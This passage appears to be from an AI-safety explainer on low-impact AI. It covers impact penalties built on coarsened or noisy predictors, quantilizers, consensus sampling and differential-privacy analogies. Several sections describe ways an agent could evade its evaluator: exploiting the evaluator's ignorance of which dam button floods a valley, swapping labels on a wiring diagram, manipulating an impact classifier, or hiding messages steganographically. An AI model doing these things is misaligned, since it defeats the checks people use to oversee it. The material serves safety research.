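Such errors disappear sooner when the theories' predictions differ more. With each observation, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory over a rival grows on average by the KL divergence between their predictions. If the divergence is 0.01, it takes about 690 observations to go from even odds to a thousand to one.

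The proof also requires the true theory to have nonzero probability from the start, and the observations to be independent draws from one fixed source. An AI that acts in the world changes what it observes, so Bengio and colleagues prove further bounds for data that aren't independent. These bounds hold only with a chosen probability, and choosing a higher one generally makes the bound looser.

If the true theory isn't among those the guardrail considers, its belief settles on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Such a theory could match nearly everything that happens and still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the guardrail might become confident and wrong, like the paperclip AI.

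Theories that differ only about an action nobody has tried are a milder problem. As with Young's hidden bit, other data can't settle which theory is right. If the theory that predicts harm keeps a substantial probability, the guardrail will keep blocking the action. This errs on the side of caution, though people lose whatever the action would have achieved.

Exact calculations over all plausible theories would take far too much computation, so a practical guardrail would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to collect data about harm, and they point out that an agent might look for situations where harm occurs but doesn't appear in the guardrail's records.

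A later paper from Bengio's group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It could supply the probabilities that a guardrail uses. Without goals, it would have no reason to choose its forecasts for their effects, unlike the newspaper's AI when it predicted a bank run.

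## Deliberately coarsened predictors

Unlike Bengio's guardrail, which gets more reliable as its predictor learns, an impact penalty that compares forecasts stops working once the forecasts are precise enough. The main proposed fix is to score an AI's actions with a separate predictor that stays limited while the AI improves.

### A fixed predictor inside the objective

The idea goes back to a reader's comment on Armstrong's 2013 post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. The AI in the post had a goal, a penalty and a module P that estimated probabilities, and Armstrong assumed that it couldn't alter these parts directly. The reader pointed out that it might still alter P indirectly, until P gave every event a probability of zero. The penalty depended on differences between P's forecasts, so it would then be zero even if the AI took over the universe.

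The reader's remedy was to write the objective as

U = G − R(P),

where G is the goal and P is a specific program that the designers supply. If the AI later built itself a better predictor, the objective would still refer to the original program. The reader added that it then wouldn't matter whether the AI learned to unravel chaos, because the penalty would use probabilities from a module "which can't figure out how to unravel chaos".

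In the toy model, this fixes σ in the penalty at, say, 10 megawatts, even if the AI's own forecast error falls to 0.1 megawatts. One extra megawatt of demand still scores 0.04, and the secret factory still scores almost 1.

Armstrong's post allowed P to be separate from the AI's planning module. It mentions that the penalty could define P by its code, so that the planning module and the penalty's module merely happened to be the same. But Armstrong also relied on the two being the same. When another reader worried about a takeover that nobody would notice, he answered that an AI that can't see the difference between two futures can't plan a takeover. That answer fails if the AI plans with a better predictor than P, because it can then plan changes that P doesn't foresee.

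Designers also have to decide what to hold constant in P. If P runs for ten years on only the data it had at the start, its forecasts of electricity demand get vaguer every year, until the error is large enough to hide even a factory that draws 100 megawatts. If P instead learns from each day's readings, its forecasts may become so precise that harmless plans score high. A workable P would need new data at about the rate the old data become outdated, and nobody can be sure of that rate in advance.

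### Adding noise to a good forecast

Another approach is to use the best predictor available and blur its forecasts before comparing them. In the toy model, noise of width w widens both bell curves from σ to √(σ² + w²), so

total variation = 2Φ(δ / 2√(σ² + w²)) − 1.

With σ at 0.1 megawatts and no noise, the penalty was useless because every plan scored close to 1. Noise separates small changes from large ones again:

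| Noise width w (megawatts) | Score for a shift of 1 | Score for a shift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | nearly 1 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

At a width of 3, better forecasting makes almost no difference. A perfect predictor (σ = 0) would raise the small shift's score from 0.1323 to 0.1324.

Adding noise to a good predictor has an advantage over using a weak one, which may get δ wrong as well as having a large σ. For example, a weak predictor with no data on a new kind of factory might predict that it will draw 1 megawatt when it will draw 100, while a good predictor with added noise would still account for the 100 megawatts.

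Even in this simple setting, a harmless action can score below 0.1 and a dangerous one above 0.95 only if the dangerous shift is at least about 16 times as large as the harmless one, whatever the width. Noise also doesn't help with unlikely disasters. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a plan with a small probability of a huge impact might get a low penalty. If a plan has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise changes nothing, its total variation can't exceed 0.01, with or without noise.

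The noise has to widen the forecast itself. If the program only adds a random number to each answer, an AI that can query it 10,000 times can cut the width from 3 to 0.03 by averaging the answers. Including one quantity in the penalty many times also weakens the noise. If the penalty covers electricity demand on each of 100 days, with separate noise of width 3 for each day, an action that adds 1 megawatt every day scores about 0.90, compared with 0.13 if the penalty covered a single day.

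If an action shifts each of 10,000 separate variables by 1, keeping its score at 0.13 would take noise of width 300. But with that much noise, a shift of 20 in a single variable would score only 0.03. It works better to score each variable separately, with noise of width 3, and take the highest score. The single large shift then scores 0.999 again, but an action that worsens each of the 10,000 variables by 1 scores only 0.13, so their total needs to be scored too, with its own noise. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme, totals were likely to saturate early because they are easy to forecast. Here that ease no longer matters, because the noise sets a minimum width.

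### Blurring the start of the forecast

In a chaotic system, the noise has to be added somewhere other than the forecasts, because an action's effect can outgrow it. In the earlier example, errors double every day, the whole range is 1, and an action shifts the starting state by 0.001. Suppose the designers use a nearly exact predictor and add noise of width 0.01 to its forecasts. The action scores 0.04 on the first day. After three days, its effect has grown to 0.008 and the action scores 0.31. After a week, it scores nearly 1.

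If the designers instead blur the starting measurements by 0.01, the blur grows along with the effect, and the score never rises above 0.04. So to make a penalty ignore butterfly effects, designers have to limit the predictor's information about the present. Adding noise to its results only sets how much ordinary, non-chaotic change the penalty allows. But blurring the starting measurements would also hide a storm that a better-informed AI steered with one precise nudge.

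Designers could also coarsen a predictor by giving it fewer variables, a shorter horizon, less data or less computing power, but the effects of these changes are harder to control.

Cutting the list from twenty billion variables to twenty thousand reduces the factor √n from about 141,000 to 141, so harmless actions are harder to detect. The shorter list also leaves out most of the places where harm might show up.

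A shorter horizon excludes distant consequences, such as those that appear only after a billion years. It doesn't help if the predictor is precise about the near future, because a butterfly effect that the predictor can follow is scored in full from the first day. Armstrong dealt with that by ignoring the first two hours, so a designer might need to exclude both the start and the distant future. The AI would then receive no penalty for harm outside the remaining window.

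Restricting a predictor's data is an unreliable way to keep it ignorant. In Young's construction, a predictor was still ignorant after a billion cases but not after one more. Coarse data can even improve a forecast. The weather model that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on 24-hour steps stayed skilful more than four times as long as the one trained on hourly steps.

Giving a predictor less computing power mainly hides consequences that take a lot of reasoning to foresee. It might keep a penalty from counting the new energy source in wedrifid's example, which followed from a one-word answer about a computer program. It wouldn't hide the extra megawatt, because adding a megawatt to a forecast takes almost no reasoning.

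### Who chooses the widths

A change of about 1.35 noise widths scores one half, so the width of the noise determines how much change is tolerated. While predictors are poor, their errors determine this tolerance without anyone choosing it. Once the errors are gone, someone has to choose a noise width for every variable.

For some variables, choosing the width of the noise is plainly a moral decision. Suppose the designers add noise of width 1,000 to the number of deaths in a country each year. A plan that kills 250 people then scores 0.10, about the same as a harmless change in electricity demand. With a width of 10, the plan would score almost 1, but so would many decisions about speed limits or hospital budgets.

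The planetary-orbit example, which Naiff and Goel take from a 2021 post by Armstrong, shows that designers can't avoid such decisions by using a single physical scale for everything. Measured by mass displaced, a slight shift in the planets' orbits counts as a bigger change than killing everyone, because the Earth weighs roughly fifteen trillion times as much as all the people on it. Noise wide enough to hide a small movement of the Earth would therefore also hide everyone's death.

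Naiff and Goel considered grouping the world into natural large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, and concluded that this doesn't work. Somebody has to specify which changes people care about. Even people's judgements of impact depend on what they believe about the world. Someone who loses their religious faith, for example, may stop regarding private blasphemy as serious.

They still think that teaching an AI what counts as impact may be easier than teaching it everything people value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a large change, though not on whether it was good. An AI can also overestimate an impact fairly safely, because doing so only makes it less useful. And a variable can stand in for other things that people value. Few people care about the Moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would disrupt many things they do care about.

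Where disagreements remain, Naiff and Goel suggest treating an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. In the toy model, if one person would choose noise of width 3 and another would choose 30, a shift of 20 scores 0.999 for the first person and 0.26 for the second. The rule takes the higher score, so the strictest person always sets the width. With millions of people, someone might object to nearly anything, and the penalty would saturate again, but for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

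They also propose learning what counts as impact from human ratings after the AI has learned its world model, perhaps by training a separate classifier. Later changes to the world model would then not distort the definition of impact. This is another form of fixed evaluator, and people would rate examples instead of choosing thousands of widths. Naiff and Goel warn that the AI may learn to manipulate the classifier.

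### Stating the observer's limits

"A predictor that can't unravel chaos" is a loose description. Information theory and cryptography offer more exact ways to define a limited observer.

One is usable information, also called V-information, where V is a fixed family of predictors. For each member of V, work out the average surprise at an outcome Y, and take the lowest. Then do the same for predictors that also know some fact X. The difference,

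usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

is how much X helps a member of that family.

Suppose V contains only bell curves with standard deviations of at least 3 megawatts, and the AI is equally likely to be on or off. With σ at 0.1, learning whether the AI is on reduces the average surprise by 0.014 nats if it adds 1 megawatt, 1.70 if it adds 20 and 4.0 if it adds 200. Unlike total variation, this reduction keeps rising with the size of the change, and it barely depends on σ once σ is small. Usable information could therefore serve as a penalty that resists saturation, but somebody has to choose V.

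Processing data can increase usable information, although it never increases ordinary information. For example, most predictors can infer nothing about the contents of an encrypted file until someone decrypts it. A penalty on usable information would therefore depend on the form in which an AI's effects appear.

Cryptographers limit the observer's computing time instead. They call two sources of data computationally indistinguishable if no practical test can tell them apart. In a version with explicit numbers, every test D that runs for at most t steps must satisfy

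|P(D answers "yes" | first source) − P(D answers "yes" | second source)| ≤ ε.

Without the time limit, the largest possible gap equals the total variation, but the limit can make it much smaller. For example, a pseudorandom generator that turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce only a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so the total variation between its output and true randomness is almost 1. Yet if the generator is secure, no feasible test does noticeably better than guessing at telling the two apart.

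If the two sources are "AI on" and "AI off", this would be a version of Armstrong and Levinstein's undetectability penalty with a limited detector. It could provide precise guarantees, though most such guarantees in cryptography rest on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. But cryptographers design generators to hide their seeds, and nothing similar hides the ordinary effects of an AI. A detector could compare electricity demand with a threshold in one step, so a time limit would have to be combined with noise.

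*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the 2026 paper by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, uses a computing limit to divide data into structure and apparent randomness. Of the programs that run within the limit, it picks the one that minimises its own length plus the average surprise that remains. This resembles ARC's surprise accounting. The program's length, called epiplexity, measures the structure a bounded observer can learn, and the remaining surprise counts as random for that observer. The split could help designers estimate how much uncertainty a predictor with a given computing budget would still have. It wouldn't work as an impact penalty by itself, because two very different worlds can contain the same amount of structure.

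*Learning a concept using only positive examples* gives an example of a safety scheme that would need such a definition. A system studies human-made burritos and then builds its own with a nanofactory, a machine that places individual atoms. The factory can make only some burritos, so the system picks from those, in proportion to how likely they are among human-made ones. Armstrong gives the post's measure of danger as the negative logarithm of the probability that a human-made burrito would be one the factory can make. If that is u bits, the expected harm, of any kind, is at most 2ᵘ times that of a human-made burrito, or 1,024 times for ten bits.

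This guarantee is weak if natural burritos already have a very high expected harm, and butterfly effects may give them one. Making any burrito could change the course of history for the worse, but an equal chance of changing it for the better offsets this. One bit of selection is enough to remove the offset, because it could exclude exactly the half of the burritos with good effects. The post suggests looking for a limit on how far a bounded computation can exploit butterfly effects.

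Computational indistinguishability would be one way to state that limit. Suppose half of all burritos have bad effects and half have good effects, and no test that runs in the available time accepts the bad ones at a rate more than one percentage point higher than the good ones. A selection that keeps half of all burritos could then raise the share with bad effects only from 50 to 50.5 percent. Proving that a real system meets this condition would be much harder than stating it.

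### Checking for saturation

A commenter on the burrito post suggested a test of whether a predictor has become too precise. The AI makes one forecast with a particular burrito and another without it. If the two are very different, either the burrito is dangerous or the AI can predict butterfly effects. To find out which, the AI repeats the comparison for many different burritos. If only a few burritos produce a large difference, those are the ones to worry about. If many do, the predictor is probably detecting butterfly effects.

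The same check would work for any impact penalty. Engineers could list a hundred actions that people agree are harmless, such as moving a chair or renaming a file, and score them whenever the predictor changes. In the toy model, the score for an extra megawatt rises gradually as σ falls, so the warning would come well before the penalty stopped working. People should supply the list, because an AI that proposed a hundred dangerous plans would produce the same pattern of scores as a predictor that is too sharp.

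Engineers could also use the check to set the noise, widening it until the typical harmless action scores 0.1. For a shift of 1 megawatt, that takes a width of about 4 megawatts. People find it easier to judge examples than to choose widths, though the examples still reflect their values. Engineers would also need to test a list of clearly dangerous plans, to make sure that the wider noise hasn't hidden them. With a measure that has no maximum, such as KL divergence, they should monitor the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

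### Capping prediction itself

A fixed or noisy predictor limits the judge but not the AI being judged. In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on how well the AI models themselves predict. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI gets its intelligence from training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor, because a program can store text in fewer bits when it predicts that text well. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the average surprise per token.

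*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to get worse and models to become more aware of tests. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they had reached a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Such a limit might also keep foresight within the range where other safety criteria work.

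Progress is fast compared with the width of that window. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on code the company had held out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one.

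Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes shared measures and calls loss, another name for log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. But he objects that it leaves out much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two further objections from Anthropic's reply. The first is that a limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The second is that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods, so a pause might end with a sudden jump in capabilities.

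Data from OpenAI's models support Kaplan's main objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released nearly three years apart. A model can therefore get much better at acting, and probably at forecasting, without its loss falling below any new limit. Anyone relying on bounded foresight would have to measure directly how well the model forecasts.

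The measure also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models have the same total log loss of 100 on a passage, but one uses 125 tokens and the other 150, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.67. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this particular difference.

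Gaming a perplexity limit is harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model could be very capable without being able to use the letter Z. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z, and a developer makes the model give each of these a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This raises the model's log-perplexity by 0.23, as much as ten years of progress at the earlier rate would lower it, but hardly affects what the model can do. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it.

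Even without gaming, lower perplexity doesn't always mean better predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a standard compact language model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a mistake. It also shows that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. For example, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60 percent is never wrong, and its average surprise is 0.51. A model that gives the right answer 99 percent nine times out of ten, and 1 percent the other time, is wrong a tenth of the time, but its average is only 0.47. A limit of 0.50 would stop the second model and allow the first, even though the first is more accurate.

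Nobody knows how far perplexity can fall, either. Larsen and colleagues credit Pachocki himself with raising this difficulty. Some of the surprise in any text is irreducible, like the floor f in the toy model. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove a fifth of the reducible surprise if the floor were 0.60, but only a twentieth if it were 0.30.

A week after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This comes closer to limiting the knowledge gap between an AI and its evaluator than a fixed perplexity limit does, because a perplexity limit isn't set relative to what people can do. Even if the perplexity limit stayed the same, the gap could shrink if people got better tools for checking AI, or grow if developers got more out of reinforcement learning.

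## Agents that know more than their evaluator

If an evaluator foresees as much as the AI, it may give every plan the maximum impact penalty. A deliberately coarsened predictor can prevent this, but the AI goes on learning while its evaluator stays limited. The evaluator may then give a low penalty to a plan that the AI knows is dangerous.

### One button in 1,024

Suppose a dam's control room has 1,024 buttons. Each opens a different combination of small valves, and one button also floods the valley. An AI is about to take over from a caretaker who doesn't know which button causes the flood and presses one at random.

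The AI's evaluator doesn't know the wiring either, so it puts the chance of a flood at 1 in 1,024 whichever button the AI chooses. The chance is the same in the baseline, where the caretaker presses the button, so the evaluator assigns every button an impact of zero. But the AI has studied the wiring and knows which button causes the flood, so it could press that button without any penalty.

Showing the evaluator the wiring helps only if the evaluator compares the right variables. If it records only whether the valley floods, the flood button scores 0.999 and every other button scores 0.001. If it also records the position of each valve, every button leads to an outcome that had a 1 in 1,024 chance in the baseline, so they all score 0.999.

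The best evaluator for the dam therefore knows all the causes but measures only coarse effects. This doesn't work for chaotic systems such as the weather. There, the evaluator must lack information about causes to ignore butterfly effects, so a better-informed AI could start a hurricane on purpose.

### How small a gap is enough

Christiano's model of a hurricane shows that even a small gap in the evaluator's knowledge can matter. In the model, flipping any one of a million events flips the outcome (a relationship called XOR). Suppose the AI controls one of the events, and the evaluator knows all the others except one, which it treats as a coin toss. The evaluator then gives the hurricane a 50 percent chance whatever the AI does, but an AI that knows the missing event can decide whether the hurricane happens.

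An AI and a separate evaluator can reach very different conclusions about the same act. An evaluator that gets one event in 100,000 wrong expects the act to make almost no difference to the chance of a hurricane, while an AI that gets one in ten million wrong can choose whether that chance is 9 percent or 91 percent. Christiano was defending a penalty based on the AI's own beliefs, which doesn't have this gap.

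Nobody is likely to know the weather that well, but secrets in software can create a similar gap in knowledge. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes ways to hide a message in an image so that no feasible inspection can detect it. A more intelligent inspector wouldn't do better, because it would still lack the secret key.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether designers should prepare for large gaps between the parts of an AI system. Christiano thought it ambitious to demand safety even if one part became omniscient and the others didn't. He expected the AI systems that design new ones to notice if huge differences arose. He was also not very worried about a design that fails at an extreme gap, as long as its designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe.

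Yudkowsky replied that if a system becomes unsafe when one part gets much smarter than another, it should detect this and limit the smarter part or suspend itself. He asked what would keep the system safe otherwise. Another commenter thought Christiano was claiming only that the situation was unlikely.

Christiano's expectation doesn't cover a coarsened evaluator, because its designers create the knowledge gap on purpose. The XOR model also suggests that it may be hard to say how large a gap is safe, since an AI and its evaluator could do equally well on a broad forecasting test and still differ on the one fact that matters.

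### Poison and unknown victims

In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky objects that counting only foreseeable effects seems to confuse beliefs about the world with the world. An evaluator that tracks total deaths would at least flag a known poison, even without knowing who will be hurt.

Tracking the total doesn't help if the evaluator doesn't know the substance is poisonous. Suppose a factory will release one of many untested compounds, and the evaluator knows only that one in 1,000 is lethal. If the AI picks the lethal one, the evaluator's forecast of total deaths stays the same. The designers could use the AI's own forecast instead, but the AI would then have a reason not to test the compound.

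### Tampering with the predictor

If an evaluator's ignorance lowers the penalty, the AI also has a reason to keep the evaluator ignorant. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too, but they don't find it fully reassuring. For example, if the penalty refers to "the output of that box over there", the AI can physically alter the box.

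Defining the predictor by its code prevents that, but Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI might still change how the predictor's inputs are prepared. At the dam, the AI could swap two labels on the wiring diagram before the evaluator reads it. The flood button would then score 0.001 instead of 0.999. The designers would have to protect every source of information the predictor uses.

### Quantilizers

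Another approach is to limit how much the AI can do with its extra knowledge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced such a design by Jessica Taylor, a researcher there, who called it a quantilizer.

A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution, which gives each action a a probability p(a), such as how often a careful person would choose it. The AI ranks the actions by how well it expects them to do its task. It keeps the best ones, up to a total probability of q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to p(a). Each action it keeps now has probability p(a)/q, and the rest have probability zero. So if P(a) is the new probability of an action, P(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by the action's harm c(a), which can't be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

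Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This holds for any kind of harm, even if the AI knows exactly which actions are harmful and the evaluator has no idea.

At the dam, the trusted distribution is the caretaker's random choice. With q = 0.1, the AI picks at random from the best tenth of the buttons, so the chance of a flood is at most 10 in 1,024, or 0.98 percent. Here are the results for other values of q, if the buttons' usefulness for the AI's task is spread evenly from 0 to 1:

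| q | Average usefulness | Highest possible chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 percent |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 9.8 percent |
| 1/1,024 | nearly 1 | 100 percent |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 nearly doubles usefulness. Lowering it again to 0.01 adds less than 5 percent and makes the worst case ten times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q can seem to keep improving performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to use the same method when it modifies itself or builds another AI.

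Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization* why the limit has to apply to each action. If a method raises any action's probability beyond that limit, all the harm might come from that action. A limit on the average departure from the trusted distribution, measured by KL divergence, is weaker. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3, from the caretaker's distribution. An AI with the same divergence could press the flood button 43 percent of the time if it otherwise chose like the caretaker, and one with a divergence of 6.9 could press the button every time.

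### Where the bound is weak

The bound is useful only if the trusted distribution is safe. If a tenth of the caretaker's buttons caused floods, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cause a flood every time.

The bound also covers only harm. An AI's selection could therefore remove the good butterfly effects that normally offset the bad ones, as with the burritos. Carey shows that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation (q = 1) has a guaranteed minimum value. If hidden losses are bounded, the AI may as well choose the action that looks best. Quantilizers do best when actions can turn out much worse than they look but not much better, and Carey considers it unsettled whether any important real tasks are like that.

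Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 1/8 chooses a number between 0 and 1 on each of two days, where higher numbers are better and the trusted distribution is uniform. Both numbers will be above 0.875. If harm occurs only when both are that high, it happens every time with the quantilizer, 64 times as often as with sampling from the trusted distribution. Choosing both numbers together from the best eighth of all pairs would limit the increase to a factor of 8.

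Taylor gives a more extreme example, in which an AI buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the sequence as a program. The AI could write a dangerous program by choosing when to buy and when to sell, even though each trade has a probability of one half under the trusted distribution. Limiting each trade separately doesn't rule this out, although an AI that ranked each trade only by its profit would have no reason to do it.

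Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this problem but makes the AI much less useful. If the AI presses one button a day for 100 days and chooses each from the best tenth, its average usefulness is 0.95. If it instead chooses a whole sequence from the best tenth of sequences, the average is about 0.55, barely better than pressing buttons at random. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

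### Learning whom to trust

In practice, designers would probably have to learn the trusted distribution from examples of human behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how this can fail. A predictor that is properly unsure what people would do in a new situation has to give some probability to actions they would never take. An AI pursuing a high reward can seek out those actions.

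Suppose an experienced caretaker never presses the flood button, and the designers learn the caretaker's habits from records. They assign 90 percent probability to a model in which the caretaker never presses the button, and 10 percent to one in which the caretaker presses it 5 percent of the time. The average probability of a press is then 0.5 percent, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise to 5 percent. The evaluator's uncertainty therefore weakens the safety criterion.

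Cohen and colleagues tested a related method, common in training language models, that limits an AI's total KL divergence from a trusted model. Their AI played a teacher and was rewarded when a student's replies sounded positive. The language model Mixtral was both the student and the trusted model. With a limit of 20, the AI often said nothing, because silence from both sides received a neutral score. Going quiet used up much of the allowed divergence at the start, but after that Mixtral assigned silence a higher probability, so staying quiet added little divergence. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original Mixtral's better 89 percent of the time.

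The result was harmless, and the models were too weak to test the full theory. The theory predicts that more training data will help only extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. The flood button then has probability zero, so neither a quantilizer nor a KL limit would allow it. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the AI asks a person for help. If the true model of the person is among those considered, requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows a practical way to compute these probabilities, and such a strict limit might prevent the AI from doing much better than people.

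Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues propose, instead compares several AI models, some of which may be malicious. The program picks a model at random, draws an answer from it and checks the probability that every model assigns to that answer. It is likely to reject an answer if only one model assigns it a high probability. If it rejects R answers in a row, it gives no answer.

If at least s of the models are safe, the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest. Nobody has to identify the safe models or define a dangerous answer. Suppose two models at the dam press buttons at random and a third always presses the flood button. Choosing a model at random would cause a flood about a third of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling causes a flood 0.19 percent of the time and presses nothing 3 percent of the time.

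In a small test with 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned an image containing a hidden credit card number. It gave no answer to 37 percent of the prompts when R was 1 and answered all of them when R was 4. But two safe language models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer, in which case consensus sampling would nearly always refuse. It also discards a brilliant answer that only one model would give, and its risk can build up over repeated use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers eventually, because frequent refusals make consensus sampling less useful.

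### Lists of permitted effects

People could also test some of the dam's buttons and allow the AI to press only those that proved harmless. If they tested 50 buttons chosen at random, the best of them would have a usefulness of 0.98 on average, and pressing it would never cause a flood as long as the wiring stayed the same. Pressing that button would be both more useful and safer than using the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but the testing itself has a 4.9 percent chance of causing a flood. The AI also can't use anything that people haven't tested, which would be a much greater loss if its job were to invent new medicines.

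For a broader task, designers might list permitted effects instead of permitted actions. Yudkowsky's *Low impact* argues that a list of forbidden effects is likely to miss dangers that appear as an AI gains new abilities. With a list of permitted effects, anything the designers forgot stays forbidden. An AI that paints cars pink needs permission for their owners to notice, but the designers can't permit every consequence of the paint, because the paint might contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves.

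Checking effects also brings back the knowledge gap, because an evaluator who can't tell ordinary paint from paint containing these machines will approve both. If the AI benefits from a longer list, it has a reason to persuade people to add effects they would reject if they understood them better.

### A precedent from privacy

Privacy researchers have faced a similar problem, because they can't know what an attacker has already learned. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) shows why they can't promise that a useful database will reveal nothing new about anyone. If an attacker knows that the broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, a database of average heights reveals her height, even if her own height isn't in it.

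Dwork therefore proposes a guarantee about the difference that one person's data can make. Let A(x) be the published result from database x, and let y be the same database with one person's data changed. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(A(x) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(y) in S).

A small ε means that each result is almost equally likely whatever that person's data are.

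Suppose a survey asks people whether they have ever stolen from work, and an app randomly reverses a quarter of the answers. A recorded "yes" is three times as likely from a thief as from anyone else, so e^ε is 3. If an employer thought there was a 1 percent chance that someone was a thief, a recorded "yes" would raise that to only 2.9 percent. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains differential privacy's guarantee using an attacker who already knows everyone's data except one person's. In this survey, even that attacker's odds that the remaining person is a thief would change by at most a factor of 3.

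*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) proves that differential privacy protects people whatever the attacker believed beforehand, and shows that this protection would fail if the definition limited total variation instead of a ratio of probabilities. A program that published the full record of one person chosen at random from 1,000 would have a total variation of at most 0.001, yet it would always expose someone. A quantilizer similarly limits the ratio for each action, so it can't concentrate all the added risk on a single action.

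Both guarantees are relative to a baseline. Differential privacy doesn't stop someone from using facts about Lithuanian women to learn about Terry Gross, and a quantilizer doesn't make a dangerous trusted distribution safe. Both guarantees also weaken with repetition. If the app asked the same question ten times and randomly decided each time whether to reverse the answer, the recorded answers could change an employer's odds by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The noise also makes the survey less useful. If half the people are thieves, the survey needs four times as many answers to estimate their number as accurately as it would without noise.

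These methods add their own noise, so better forecasts of the world don't remove it, unlike the noise in impact penalties, which comes from the predictor's ignorance. But the attacker or AI must still be unable to predict the added noise. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) assumes nothing about the attacker's beliefs except that they are independent of the random numbers the method uses. Likewise, if an AI could predict that a quantilizer's random draw would pick the 37th button on its list, it could put the flood button there. Designers could prevent this by having the AI submit its list first, then making the draw with a physical source of randomness that the AI can't predict or influence.
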